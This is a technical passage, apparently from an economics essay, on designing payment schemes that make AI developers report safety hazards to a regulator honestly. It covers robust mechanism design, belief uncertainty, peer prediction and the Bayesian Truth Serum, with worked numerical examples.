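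The flat fee failed because of this same problem. Under the first table, payments that depend on the rival's report solved it because the two types put different weights on $d(H)$ and $d(L)$. Those weights no longer matter once honesty has to be best against each report separately. Bigger rewards and fines don't help, because they only change $d$. Allowing honest developers to lose money doesn't help either, because the argument doesn't depend on a no-loss guarantee.

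Learning the prior each time and adjusting the payments would not be enough either. When the developers' findings are independent, both types expect the same payment from any bet, so the extra payment they expect for reporting H would again have to be at least 10 and at most 4, which is impossible. A regulator that insists on honesty under every prior therefore includes priors under which it could not get honest reports even if it knew the prior. It may do better by excluding implausible beliefs.

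The problem arises because a false alarm costs an L developer less than a truthful report costs an H developer. If a false alarm cost an L developer 12 instead of 4, a flat payment of 11 for every report of H would work under every belief, and no honest developer would lose money.

The general condition comes from adding together two incentive constraints. Take two possible types of the same developer, $\theta_i$ and $\theta_i'$, and hold the rival's report fixed. One constraint prevents $\theta_i$ from posing as $\theta_i'$, and the other prevents the reverse. When costs depend only on a developer's own type, the payments cancel and leave

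$$c_i(\theta_i;\theta_i) + c_i(\theta_i';\theta_i') \le c_i(\theta_i';\theta_i) + c_i(\theta_i;\theta_i')$$

The condition requires that the two types cannot lower their combined costs by swapping reports. In the example, honest reports cost 10 + 0 and swapped reports cost 0 + 4, so the condition fails. With costly false alarms, swapped reports cost 12 and the condition holds.

Auction theorists call this condition monotonicity. For a single item, Chung and Ely (2004) state in *Foundations of Dominant Strategy Mechanisms* that honest bidding can be a dominant strategy if and only if a bidder's chance of winning never falls when its own value rises and the other bids stay the same. When there are many possible values on one scale, it is enough to check each value against the next one up.

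A regulator that wants to restrict H developers is like a city that wants to give a contract to the builder with the highest costs. Any payment that satisfies that builder is even more attractive to one with lower costs, who will therefore pretend to have high costs. Auctions normally avoid this problem because the seller wants the buyer who will pay the most to win. Many of the positive results on dominant-strategy schemes come from auctions, so they apply to disclosure only where false alarms cost developers at least as much as true ones.

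### When one developer's evidence affects another

So far, each developer's costs have depended only on its own evidence. If restrictions become harsher when both developers have found the same hazard, each developer's costs also depend on the other's evidence, and ex post incentive compatibility becomes a weaker condition than dominant-strategy incentive compatibility.

Even the weaker of these two conditions can be very hard to meet. In *The Limits of Ex Post Implementation*, Jehiel, Meyer-ter-Vehn and colleagues (2006) studied settings in which each participant's information has several dimensions and also affects the others' payoffs. A developer's evidence could easily be like this, for instance if it bears on both how much damage a flaw could do and how easily an attacker could find it. Jehiel and colleagues proved that, except in coincidental cases, the only deterministic decision rules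 that satisfy ex post incentive compatibility choose the same outcome whatever anyone reports. Larger payments don't change this. A rule that responds to reports could satisfy the condition only if the participants' trade-offs between the dimensions of information matched in a way that they generally don't.

The theorem doesn't cover rules that randomise, or evidence that a single number can summarise. In a standard auction model with single-number evidence, a bidder's value is its own signal plus $\gamma$ times the other bidders' signals. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* reports that $\gamma < 1$ is enough for ex post incentive compatibility in this model. This roughly means that each bidder's own information must matter more to it than anyone else's does. Ruling out bad equilibria requires a substantially stronger condition.

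Where ex post schemes exist, requiring one may still leave the designer worse off. *Allocating Common-Value Goods* describes a case in which the best ex post scheme simply allocates the goods efficiently, while a Bayesian scheme gives the designer a strictly better result by exploiting each participant's uncertainty about what the others have seen. In some other classes of problem, every Bayesian scheme has an ex post counterpart with an equivalent outcome, so the designer loses nothing by requiring an ex post scheme.

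### Whether caution justifies simple schemes

Wilson's doctrine doesn't obviously lead to simple schemes. Chung and Ely (2007) point out that a designer who knows less could ask more questions, even asking each participant for its beliefs, its beliefs about others' beliefs, and so on. Chung and Ely wanted to know why ignorance should ever lead a designer to a scheme that asks for so little information.

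Their defence concerns an auctioneer who trusts its estimate of what bidders would pay but knows nothing reliable about what they believe. A dominant-strategy auction earns the same average revenue whatever the bidders believe, while a more elaborate auction may earn more under some beliefs and less under others. If each elaborate auction earns no more than the dominant-strategy auction under at least some beliefs, an auctioneer who judges auctions by their worst case can reasonably choose the dominant-strategy auction.

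One of Chung and Ely's examples has two bidders. The first values the item at 4 or 9, and the second at 5 or 11. In the best dominant-strategy auction, the seller offers the item to the second bidder for 11, then to the first for 9, and keeps it if both refuse. With the probabilities they assume, the seller earns 7.1 on average. If the bidders' beliefs came from those probabilities, the seller could use Crémer-McLean bets to collect the full surplus of 8.6.

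Chung and Ely then construct beliefs that make the bets useless. When the first bidder's value is 4, the auctioneer thinks the second bidder's value is high with probability 1/2, while the first bidder thinks the probability is 2/5. Any side bet on this disagreement that appeals to both the auctioneer and the low-value bidder also appeals to the same bidder when its value is high, and the auctioneer's gain disappears once both types accept. A bet that separates the two types, so that the auctioneer can sell to the low-value type, loses the auctioneer at least 0.5 on average when it faces the low-value type. Under these beliefs, no auction earns more than 7.1.

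They prove the general result for "regular" distributions, where the monotonicity condition doesn't stop the seller from choosing its preferred allocation. The defence can fail for other distributions. In another example, one bidder always values the item more than the other, and the monotonicity condition forces the seller to choose a worse allocation. In that example, a seller who maximises expected revenue would never choose a dominant-strategy auction, whatever it thought the bidders believed.

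The beliefs used in the proof are generally inconsistent with a common prior, and for some distributions no beliefs derived from a common prior could replace them. Chung and Ely don't regard this as a weakness, since economists dispute the common prior assumption and a follower of Wilson has little reason to insist on it.

In his 2017 reply, *(No) foundations of dominant-strategy mechanisms*, Tilman Börgers showed that every dominant-strategy scheme in these settings is *dominated*, meaning that some other scheme never does worse and sometimes does better. Börgers, Li and Wang explain in *Undominated Mechanisms* (2024) that his argument relies on side bets between participants whose beliefs don't come from a common prior. Disagreement makes such bets profitable. For example, developer 1 valued the ticket that pays 1 if both developers turn out to be H at 0.48, and developer 2 valued it at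 0.12, so a middleman could buy it from developer 2 for 0.25, sell it to developer 1 for 0.35, and keep 0.10 whatever happened. An actual scheme would also have to stop developers from changing their reports to win the bet.

The reply weakens the case for the worst-case standard more than the case for dominant-strategy schemes. Two schemes can have the same worst case even though one is better everywhere else. Kambhampati (2026), in *Lexicographic Robustness and the Efficiency of Optimal Mechanisms*, shows that many schemes can meet the standard, including dominated ones. He therefore adds tests that break ties by comparing performance outside the worst case. A safety regulator also has less reason than an auctioneer to want the extra revenue from side bets, because its purpose is to learn about hazards, and profiting from companies that disagree about the odds doesn't help it do that.

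The worst-case standard gives almost no guidance for the two developers. Every scheme fails to produce honest reports under some belief, so a regulator that looked only at the worst case might as well spend nothing. Hartline recommends comparing a scheme with the best that a fully informed designer could have achieved under the same prior, and choosing the scheme that guarantees the highest fraction of that best result. In his example, a seller has one buyer, who values an item at between 1 and *h*. To maximise its worst-case revenue, the seller always charges 1, which could be as little as 1% of the attainable revenue if *h* is 100. If it instead chooses its price at random from a suitable distribution, it can guarantee about 18% of the attainable revenue whatever the buyer's value. Under this standard, a disclosure scheme wouldn't be penalised for its results under priors for which nobody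 could have designed a better one.

### Schemes that use what participants know

Hartline's proof applies to schemes in which participants report only their types. In an *indirect* scheme, they make other choices, such as naming a price or picking a contract, and those choices can depend on beliefs the designer doesn't share. The revelation principle normally makes indirect schemes unnecessary, because a designer can play the participants' strategies for them. The designer can't do that if the strategies depend on a prior it doesn't know.

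Whitmeyer (2026), in *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle*, proves that this is a general limit. If at least two participants have at least two types each, the revelation principle holds for every setting only when the designer knows the participants' common prior. In one of his examples, the designer wants to choose 0 or 1 to match the type of participant 2, who always prefers 0 and so can't give useful information. Participant 1 wants the same match as the designer and knows which type is more likely, but has no private type to report. No direct scheme can use that knowledge, but the designer can use it by letting participant 1 choose.

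Hartline's review gives a more striking example, in which a buyer and a seller bargain over one item. The buyer's value and the seller's cost are private and independent. Both sides know the distributions, but the designer doesn't. The *random-proposer mechanism* tosses a fair coin to choose which side makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. It guarantees at least half of the *second-best* gains from trade, which are the largest gains that a designer who knew the prior could achieve with BIC, voluntary participation and no deficit on average.

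The proof is short. A proposer that knows the distributions can get at least as much as it would under the second-best scheme, because its offer is the best scheme for its own side. The other side never loses, since it can refuse. Each side proposes half the time, so their combined expected gains are at least half of the second-best total. The guarantee can't be improved, because for some distributions the mechanism achieves barely more than half.

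By contrast, no direct scheme that avoids a deficit guarantees any positive fraction. By the point-mass argument, such a scheme must satisfy the strict conditions for every value $v$ and cost $c$. Suppose that every profitable trade went ahead with probability at least $\rho > 0$, and take a pair that trades with probability exactly $\rho$. The buyer could claim a value just above $c$ and still trade with probability at least $\rho$. A buyer who really had that value must be willing to take part, so the price is low enough to leave the actual buyer a gain of almost $\rho(v-c)$. The seller can secure the same gain by claiming a cost just below $v$. Together they must receive about $2\rho(v-c)$, but their trade creates only $\rho(v-c)$, and a scheme that avoids a deficit cannot make up the difference.

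A designer who uses only direct schemes can lose part of the best guarantee. Hartline calls the share lost the *revelation gap*. The gap is 100% in this case but smaller in others. For example, when someone sells an item after seeing one past buyer's value, the gap is between about 16% and 31% for a common class of distributions.

A regulator can't assume that disclosure has a similar solution. In the bargaining problem, direct schemes fail because they aren't allowed to run a deficit. With a subsidy, the designer could charge the buyer the seller's cost and pay the seller the buyer's value, which would make honesty a dominant strategy for both. The two developers' problem is a failure of monotonicity, which no subsidy can fix.

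The proof for the random proposer also assumes that the designer wants to maximize the sum of the participants' gains. The public benefits from a hazard report, but neither developer's payoff includes that benefit. A developer chosen by coin toss to set the terms would probably propose silence or a very large fee. And if the developers disagree about the prior or misjudge it, the regulator can no longer reliably infer the information it lacks from their choices.

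No game can produce honest disclosure under a prior that makes developers' findings independent. If one did, the revelation principle would turn it into a direct scheme with payments tailored to that prior, and no such scheme exists. An indirect scheme can help only if developers' evidence changes what they think about their rivals. The regulator would then have to offer choices from which it could infer both what the developers believe and what they have found. It could even ask them for the prior and compare their answers. Hartline is wary of that approach and treats the theorems showing that it can work perfectly as evidence that something is wrong with the model.

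## The case that approximate knowledge of beliefs is enough

A scheme that keeps developers honest under every belief has to work even for an L developer that is certain its rival has found a serious hazard. A regulator that knows how similarly the two companies train and test their models has little reason to plan for such a developer. It may be confident that an H developer's belief about its rival is around 0.8 and far from 0.3, even if it can't give the exact value.

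The middle position is that the regulator should use approximate knowledge of developers' beliefs. It lists the beliefs that each type of developer might plausibly hold, and looks for payments that keep developers honest under all of those beliefs, ignoring any others. Zhou (2025) supports this position by generalising Chung and Ely's defence of cautious schemes, and shows that in settings with payments such schemes are optimal for a designer that faces ambiguity about what participants believe.

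### Payments with a margin of error

Suppose the regulator's estimates of 0.8 and 0.3 may each be off by up to $d$. Let $x$ be the extra payment for reporting H instead of L when the rival reports H, and let $y$ be the extra payment when the rival reports L. These were written $d(H)$ and $d(L)$ above, but from here on $d$ is the margin of error. A developer that thinks its rival is H with probability $p$ expects to be paid $y + p(x-y)$ more for reporting H than for reporting L.

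If $x$ is larger than $y$, this amount rises with $p$. The H developer that is hardest to persuade is therefore the one with the lowest plausible belief, and the L developer with the strongest temptation is the one with the highest. If both are honest, so is everyone else:

$$y + (0.8-d)(x-y) \ge 10$$

$$y + (0.3+d)(x-y) \le 4$$

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

$$(0.5-2d)(x-y) \ge 6, \quad\text{so}\quad x-y \ge \frac{6}{0.5-2d}$$

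Making $y$ larger than $x$ doesn't help, because H developers would then value the payments less than L developers do. At the smallest workable gap, both constraints hold with equality, which determines $x$ and $y$. The last column of this table assumes that the regulator pays nothing for reports of L and that the first table of probabilities is correct.

| Margin of error $d$ | $x$ | $y$ | Gap $x-y$ | Average spending |
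|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.4 | 0.4 | 12 | 12 |
| 0.1 | 16 | −4 | 20 | 14.4 |
| 0.2 | 34 | −26 | 60 | 26.4 |
| 0.25 | none | none | none | none |

A margin of 0.1 costs the regulator only 2.4 more than the benchmark of 12. The regulator pays the developer 16 for a report of H that the rival matches and fines it 4 for one that the rival doesn't match. By comparison, the payment of 13 or nothing fails as soon as an L developer's belief is about 0.008 too high.

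The cost then rises steeply. At a margin of 0.24, the regulator would need a payment of 142 and a fine of 158. At 0.25, an H developer and an L developer might both put the chance of an H rival at 0.55. Their expected extra payment would then have to be both at least 10 and at most 4, which is impossible.

Most of the added spending is rent, because the regulator has to satisfy the most pessimistic H developer it considers plausible. An H developer whose belief is actually 0.8 therefore expects to gain 2 at a margin of 0.1 and 12 at a margin of 0.2. An honest H developer also risks a larger loss as the margin widens. If its rival reports L, it loses 14 at a margin of 0.1 and 36 at a margin of 0.2.

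The same method works for all three failures of the common prior. Suppose the regulator can't tell whether developers are using the first table or the low-hazard one. An H developer's belief is then between 0.6 and 0.8, and an L developer's is between 0.1 and 0.3. A payment of 18 and a fine of 2 keep both types honest throughout those ranges. They work whether the developers start from the same table or different ones, because each developer's constraint involves only its own belief. They also work if the regulator is sure that the developers are wrong, provided that it plans for their beliefs rather than its own.

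Even with a margin of error about findings, the two developers can still both raise false alarms or both stay silent, as they could under the 13-or-nothing scheme. Any payments that make both types honest here have $y$ no higher than 0.4 and $x$ no lower than 12.4, so if one developer always gives the same report, the other does best to copy it. *Full Implementation and Belief Restrictions* (Ollár and Penta, 2017) shows that honesty is the only outcome if the payments make each participant's best report depend weakly enough on what the others do. The two developers' payments can't do this, because only the rival's report separates H from L.

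### When the ranges are far enough apart

In their 2018 paper on uncertain beliefs, Lopomo and colleagues worked out the general condition. They give each type $k$ a convex set of possible beliefs, $\Pi_k$, in place of a single belief. *Set-valued convex independence* requires that no belief in a type's set is a weighted average of beliefs from the other types' sets. Writing $\text{co}$ for the set of all such averages, this is

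$$\Pi_k \cap \text{co}\Big(\bigcup_{m \ne k} \Pi_m\Big) = \varnothing \quad\text{for every type } k$$

The argument is the same as for Crémer and McLean's bets, except that the flat boundary now separates two regions instead of a region and a point. This boundary gives charges $z_k$ whose expected value is at most zero under every belief in $\Pi_k$, exactly zero under at least one of them, and positive under every belief in the other types' sets. The designer then raises the stakes as before.

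An honest developer never expects to lose on this bet and usually expects to gain. "Full extraction" is therefore a weaker requirement than before, since the designer only has to remove all of the rent under one plausible belief. Lopomo and colleagues considered requiring zero rent under every plausible belief. But if the set of beliefs is rich enough, only a fixed charge has the same expected value under all of them, so that requirement would rule out bets.

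Their main example is *epsilon-contamination*. The designer has a best guess $\pi_k$ for each type and allows for any belief of the form

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\pi_k + \varepsilon\,\pi'$$

where $\pi'$ can be anything at all. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, an H developer's belief lies between 0.72 and 0.82 and an L developer's between 0.27 and 0.37. The two ranges meet when $\varepsilon$ reaches one third.

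If the best guesses satisfy Crémer and McLean's condition, full extraction is still possible when $\varepsilon$ is small enough. It always fails when $\varepsilon$ is large enough, because one type's set of beliefs eventually contains another's. Any charge that the first type accepts under all of its beliefs then costs the second no more, even if the second has more rent to give up. However small a limit the designer puts on $\varepsilon$, some best guesses satisfy the condition but are so close together that uncertainty within that limit makes full extraction impossible.

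When the sets overlap heavily, the designer may be able to offer only one contract. Each type must weakly prefer its own contract under every belief in its set, so under a belief that two types share, their contracts must have the same expected cost. If they share enough beliefs, the contracts must be identical. A seller can tolerate this. If the seller's own belief is among those of the type with the lowest rent, its best option is to charge everyone that lowest rent, which looks much more like an ordinary price than a Crémer-McLean lottery does. But a safety regulator that offers a single contract pays the same for either report, so nobody reports a hazard.

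Lopomo and colleagues conclude that full extraction is "neither generically possible nor generically impossible", so the "almost all" result for single beliefs has no counterpart for sets of beliefs. If two ranges of beliefs are clearly apart, they stay apart after a small change to either one, and if one range lies well inside another, it stays inside. Neither case is a rare exception, so a regulator can't assume that full extraction is possible. It has to compare the distance between the types' beliefs with its own margin of error, which for the two developers means comparing 0.5 with $2d$.

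The sets can also represent the developer's own uncertainty rather than the regulator's. A developer may not have a single probability for its rival's findings, and may prefer one report to another only if it is better under every probability the developer takes seriously. Truman Bewley developed this model of choice in the 1980s. It allows a weaker standard, which a scheme meets if no lie is better than honesty under all of the developer's probabilities. Many more schemes meet this standard, but a developer may still lie under them. Under the 13-or-nothing payment, an L developer with probabilities from 0.2 to 0.4 expects to lose 1.4 from a false alarm at one end of the range and gain 1.2 at the other. It can't rank its two reports, so it might send either.

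### When any error is too much

The two developers can tolerate an error of almost 0.25 because their beliefs are 0.5 apart. If evidence comes in many grades, developers with neighbouring grades will have much closer beliefs. The regulator must still decide which grades a developer should report as a hazard. If stronger evidence leads to harsher restrictions, a developer just above that line loses slightly more by reporting than one just below it. With any margin of error, the regulator must allow that both might hold the same belief about their rival, and so expect the same payment. No payment can be high enough to make the first developer report but too low to make the second report, because the first loses more by reporting.

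*Locally robust implementation and its limits* (Jehiel, Meyer-ter-Vehn and Moldovanu, 2012) studies such small errors. It calls a decision rule *locally robust* if some set of payments keeps participants honest under all beliefs sufficiently close to a benchmark.

This requirement is weaker than ex post incentive compatibility. In one of the paper's examples, types run from 0 to 1 and an outcome is worth $\theta_i(3\theta_j - 1)$ to participant $i$. If the participant thinks all values of $\theta_j$ are equally likely, it expects the outcome to be worth more when its own type is higher. If it is certain that $\theta_j = 0$, the outcome is worth less when its own type is higher. A rule that chooses the outcome only for high values of $\theta_i$ can therefore make honest reporting optimal for every belief near the first without being ex post incentive compatible.

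Their main result is negative, though. It extends the 2006 impossibility theorem on ex post schemes to this weaker requirement, again for information that has several dimensions and affects the other participant's payoff. For almost all payoffs in the class they study, no rule that responds smoothly to everyone's information is locally robust, even if payments can depend on participants' stated beliefs.

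Honest disclosure requires two kinds of condition. The first is an inequality, the counterpart of monotonicity, which survives a small change in beliefs if it holds on average with room to spare. The second is an equality. If a developer's evidence gets worse in severity, then in ease of discovery, and then returns to where it started by a different route, the changes in the developer's payoff must add up to zero. Suppose this must hold on average under every belief near the benchmark. Mixing a small extra probability of one rival type into the benchmark gives such a belief, and the average stays at zero only if the changes also add up to zero for that type alone. Honesty across even the smallest neighbourhood of beliefs therefore requires the equality to hold ex post, for every rival type, which almost no rule satisfies.

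Jehiel and his co-authors suggest letting decisions vary slightly with beliefs, instead of prescribing a single decision for each combination of evidence. They cite work by Meyer-ter-Vehn and Morris in which a planner gets close to the best outcome this way.

A similar result holds without payments. *Ordinal Bayesian incentive compatibility in random assignment model* (Dasgupta and Mishra, 2021) studies rules that assign objects by lottery to people who report rankings. Under the *probabilistic serial* rule, everyone accumulates probability of getting their favourite available object at the same speed. Once the probabilities for an object add up to one, the people accumulating it move on to their next available choice. Suppose one person prefers three objects in the order c, a, b, while the other two report a, b, c and c, a, b. The first person gets one of their top two objects with probability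 2/3 if they report honestly, and 3/4 if they report a, c, b.

If people think all rankings are equally likely, such opportunities average out, and honest reporting is optimal under a large class of rules, including this one. A stricter requirement is that honest reporting be optimal for every prior in some neighbourhood, however small, of a prior under which people's rankings are independent and identically distributed. If a rule meets this requirement and a mild monotonicity condition, honest reporting must be optimal whatever the others report. With four or more people, no such rule can both be efficient and treat people with the same ranking equally.

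These results don't contradict the table of $x$ and $y$, because they concern settings without the kind of gap that exists between the two developers' beliefs. In the first setting, neighbouring types can share beliefs. In the second, everyone has the same belief about the others, whatever their own ranking.

### Knowing one average exactly

A regulator may also know one thing about beliefs precisely and everything else only vaguely. In *Incentive Compatibility and Belief Restrictions*, Ollár and Penta (2025) ask which facts about beliefs are useful. They show that every scheme that induces honest reporting under all beliefs in a given set consists of the payments that a designer with no information about beliefs would use, plus a term that relies on what the designer does know.

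In their main example, a government spends $K(\theta_1 + \theta_2)$ on reducing pollution, where $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are two people's productivities. The spending benefits person 1 and hurts person 2, in each case in proportion to their own productivity. Person 2 is in the position of an H developer, since the rule imposes more on this person exactly when it hurts more. With the basic payments alone, reporting $m$ when the truth is $\theta_2$ changes person 2's payoff by

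$$+\tfrac{K}{2}(m-\theta_2)^2$$

so honesty is the worst possible report. Now suppose the government knows that each person expects the other's productivity to be half their own. It knows nothing else about their beliefs. Ollár and Penta add a term to person 2's payment, $-K(m_2^2 - 4m_1m_2)$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the reports. At the expected value of $m_1$, this costs a liar $K(m-\theta_2)^2$. The net effect of a lie is therefore

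$$-\tfrac{K}{2}(m-\theta_2)^2$$

and honesty is best.

More generally, suppose the designer knows how each participant's expectation of some feature of the others' types changes with the participant's own type. If that expectation always rises or always falls as the participant's type increases, some payments will induce honest reporting under any decision rule. The link between type and expectation can be very weak, but the payments then become very large. In the pollution example, the added term is inversely proportional to the strength of the link.

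Participants usually keep some rent unless the designer knows their beliefs completely, and the rent shrinks as the designer learns more. Leaving rent also helps separate a developer with ambiguous evidence from both H and L developers, which no fair bet could do. If the regulator lets H and L developers profit from their own bets, it can give each of them a reason not to choose the bet meant for the ambiguous developer.

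The weakness is that the average has to be exactly right. If person 2 expects person 1's productivity to be half their own plus $\delta$, their best report in the example is $\theta_2 + 4\delta$. Ollár and Penta also prove that the added term can't help when a designer knows beliefs only approximately in every respect and neighbouring types can share the same beliefs. Exact honesty is possible in that case only if the basic payments already achieve it, which they don't when reporting costs rise with the strength of the evidence.

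Exact knowledge of one average is therefore more useful here than rough knowledge of everything, but a regulator of AI developers is much more likely to have rough knowledge. The failure is gradual, however. An error of 0.01 in the average moves the report by 0.04, and a regulator that uses graded reports to decide how closely to inspect a model could probably tolerate that.

### Learning the table from past findings

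A regulator might estimate the table from earlier findings instead of guessing at beliefs. Fu and colleagues show that collecting enough cases to identify the right table, and then using the payments designed for it, can waste data. Telling apart two distributions that differ by a small amount $\varepsilon$ can take on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ samples, even when a better scheme needs only one.

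The better scheme puts the sample into the payment itself. Suppose the regulator knows that either the first table or the low-hazard table is right, and can look up one past pair of developers drawn from the same table. It pays the following for a report of H, and nothing for a report of L:

| | Past pair was both H | Any other past pair |
|---|---|---|
| **Rival reports H** | 8.93 | 15.60 |
| **Rival reports L** | −3.07 | 3.60 |

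Under the first table, the past pair was both H with probability 0.48, so the payments average 12.4 if the rival reports H and 0.4 if it reports L. Under the low-hazard table, that probability is 0.12 and the averages are 14.8 and 2.8. Under either table, an H developer expects exactly 10 and an L developer that raises a false alarm expects exactly 4, so the regulator removes all the rent without learning which table is right. The regulator must draw the sample after the reports come in, because an H developer that already knew the past pair was both H would expect only about 6.5 under the first table and would stay silent.

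Fu and colleagues prove that $n - k + 1$ samples are enough for a list of $n$ candidate distributions that span $k$ dimensions, and that the worst case requires that many. With two developers who have two types each, a distribution is a table with four entries, so $k$ is at most 4. The regulator might need seven samples for ten candidate tables and 997 for a thousand.

Albert, Conitzer and colleagues, in *Mechanism Design for Correlated Valuations*, object that this result is in a sense too strong, because the degree of correlation hardly matters. They attribute this to the finite list. They show that when the true distribution could be anything and the correlation is too weak, no procedure with a finite number of samples can guarantee nearly optimal revenue. With enough correlation, a manageable number of samples is enough.

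Their own method is close to the table of $x$ and $y$. The designer estimates the distribution, puts a confidence region around the estimate, and requires honesty and voluntary participation to hold for every distribution inside it. A wider region is less likely to miss the true distribution but leaves more rent to the participants, so the designer chooses the width to balance the two. With high probability, the resulting scheme does at least as well as any ex post scheme. This guarantee is useful in an auction, but the two developers have no honest ex post scheme to compare the result with.

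Albert and colleagues have online advertising in mind, where platforms constantly repeat nearly identical auctions and keep detailed records. Disclosure by frontier AI developers offers far less data. By the usual formula for a 95% confidence interval, the regulator would need about 80 cases in which a particular developer was L to estimate an L developer's belief to within 0.1. Because developers are L 40% of the time, that requires about 200 past pairs. If six companies each finished testing a major model four times a year, and the regulator paired them off, it would collect 12 pairs a year and need about 17 years. For a margin of 0.2, it would need about four years, but would then have to use the payment of 34 and the fine of 26. These figures are optimistic because they treat the pairs as independent draws from a fixed table, although the models, tests and safeguards all change over time.

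The records would also have to show what past developers had found, which may differ from what they reported. Even a perfect record of findings wouldn't reveal beliefs unless developers drew the same conclusions from it. Fu and colleagues argue that critics of full extraction should worry less about assuming that the auctioneer has precise knowledge and more about assuming that the bidders do.

A regulator could start with a wide margin and narrow it as honest reports accumulate. But developers would know that their reports affect their later payments. At a margin of 0.2, an H developer whose belief is 0.8 expects to gain 12 from each report. At a margin of 0.1, it expects to gain only 2, so it has a reason to slow the regulator's learning.

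## The case for asking developers about each other's answers

A regulator that can't learn the table from past findings could ask the developers for it. Several schemes do this by asking each participant what it found and what it expects the others to answer. They were designed mainly for product reviews and opinion polls, where people also hold private information that nobody can check.

### Treating a report as a forecast

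These schemes build on *peer prediction*, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004) designed for people who rate products in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*. In their example, half of all products are good. A buyer has a good experience 85% of the time with a good product and 45% of the time with a bad one. A buyer who has a bad experience still thinks the next buyer has a 54% chance of a good one. If the rating site rewarded only agreement with the next buyer, this buyer would report a good experience.

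Peer prediction instead treats the report as a forecast of what the next buyer will say. Because the site knows all these probabilities, it can read a bad report as a 54% chance that the next buyer will be happy, and a good report as a 71% chance. It then scores the forecast against the next buyer's report with a *proper scoring rule*, a formula under which people score highest on average by stating the probability they believe. Under the logarithmic rule, for example, the score is the natural logarithm of the probability assigned to what happened. The disappointed buyer expects to score −0.69 with an honest report and −0.75 with a false one, and so does better by being honest if the next buyer is honest too.

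For the two developers, the quadratic rule is more convenient. If someone forecasts an event with probability $p$, the rule pays them $2p - p^2$ if the event happens and $1 - p^2$ if it doesn't. Someone who believes $p$ but states $p'$ loses $(p-p')^2$ on average. A report of H counts as a forecast of 0.8 that the rival is H, and a report of L as a forecast of 0.3, so either lie costs 0.25 on average. If the regulator multiplies the score by 12 and adds a flat fee of 7 for each report of H, a developer that reports H instead of L receives 12.4 more when its rival reports H and 0.4 more when its rival reports L. These are the payments found earlier for a regulator with no margin of error.

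Peer prediction is therefore a convenient way to construct Crémer and McLean's kind of bet, and like that bet it needs a shared prior that the designer knows. Miller and colleagues suggest estimating the prior from past ratings. Witkowski and Parkes, in *Peer Prediction without a Common Prior* (2012), object that past ratings can reveal the right prior only if people rated honestly without peer prediction, in which case nobody needed it.

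### Answers that are surprisingly common

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian Truth Serum, published in 2004, removes the need for the designer to know the prior. Each respondent gives an answer and predicts what share of the others will give each possible answer. Let $a_k$ be the actual share that gives answer $k$, let $g_k$ be one respondent's prediction of that share, and let $\bar g_k$ be the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. A respondent who answers $k$ receives an *information score* of

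$$\ln \frac{a_k}{\bar g_k}$$

and a *prediction score* of

$$\sum_j a_j \ln \frac{g_j}{a_j}$$

The information score is positive when an answer is more common than the group predicted. The prediction score is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise.

Suppose a regulator surveys a large group of developers and outside testers about a new kind of flaw. Either the flaw is widespread and 90% of them hold evidence of it, or it is rare and 20% do. They share a prior that puts the chance of a widespread flaw at 4/7. The probabilities for any two respondents are then the same as in the first table, so those with evidence predict that 80% of the others will answer H, and those without it predict 30%. For now, an answer has no consequences beyond the score. If everyone is honest, the results are these:

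| | Flaw is widespread | Flaw is rare |
|---|---|---|
| **Share answering H** | 90% | 20% |
| **Group's prediction of that share** | 72.5% | 36.5% |
| **Information score for answering H** | 0.22 | −0.60 |
| **Information score for answering L** | −0.82 | 0.38 |

A respondent with evidence assigns probability 6/7 to the flaw being widespread, and expects a score of 0.10 from answering H and −0.65 from answering L. A respondent without evidence assigns probability 6/7 to the flaw being rare, and expects −0.48 from answering H and 0.21 from answering L. Both therefore expect a higher score from telling the truth.

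Honesty is an equilibrium because a respondent's own finding changes its estimate of how common that finding is. A respondent with evidence expects more H answers than the group predicts, because the group includes respondents without evidence, who predict fewer. The same reasoning applies to L answers.

The proof makes this exact. Write $\omega$ for the true state of the world, here widespread or rare, and $s$ for another respondent's finding. When the others are honest, the information score for answer $k$ is the average, over the other respondents, of

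$$\ln \frac{P(k \mid \omega)}{P(k \mid s)} = \ln \frac{P(\omega \mid k, s)}{P(\omega \mid s)}$$

The two sides are equal by Bayes' rule if respondents' findings are independent once the state is fixed. The right-hand side measures how much the answer $k$ improves a forecast of the true state by someone who already knows $s$. If a respondent reports its true finding, the resulting forecast is the one it would make itself if it also knew $s$. By Gibbs' inequality, the respondent expects no other forecast to have a higher logarithmic score, so it expects no other answer to do better. The prediction score is also logarithmic, so it rewards an honest prediction.

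The regulator never uses the 4/7, the 90% or the 20%. It could even work out the first table from the replies. If people who answer H predict 80% and people who answer L predict 30%, the overall probability of H must be 0.6.

But the respondents must share a prior, even though the regulator doesn't know it. Suppose one L developer starts from the first table, while everyone else starts from the low-hazard table and so predicts 60% if they have evidence and 10% if they don't. This developer knows what the others predict and thinks they are wrong. It has found nothing but still expects H to be surprisingly common, so it has an incentive to raise a false alarm, with an expected score of 0.37 for answering H and −0.17 for answering L.

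*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) points out that the replies can easily be used to check whether priors are the same, and adds that no study has reported doing this. A regulator could see whether developers that gave the same answer also made the same prediction. If their predictions differed widely, the regulator would have reason to distrust the answers.

*An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (2016) lists three more assumptions. The prior must treat respondents as interchangeable, their findings must be independent once the state is fixed, and the group must be large. Prelec also showed that under these conditions no equilibrium gives a higher average information score than honesty, though some dishonest equilibria can match it. For example, nobody's score would change if everyone swapped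 H and L in both their answers and their predictions.

### Small groups and private priors

Few companies train frontier models, so the need for a large group is a serious obstacle. *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations* (Witkowski and Parkes, 2014) gives an example with three people in which someone with evidence expects a total score of −0.45 for answering honestly and 0.30 for denying the evidence. How large the group must be depends on the prior, so a regulator that doesn't know the prior can't tell whether its group is large enough. The original score also has no lower limit, so a respondent that predicts 0% for an answer somebody gives can lose any amount.

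Their robust version works with as few as three participants and never charges anyone. It raises the second participant's prediction $g$ if the first participant answers H and lowers it if the first answers L, in either case by the smaller of $g$ and $1-g$. It then scores the adjusted prediction with the quadratic rule, using the third participant's answer as the event. The first participant earns this score plus a separate quadratic score for its own prediction.

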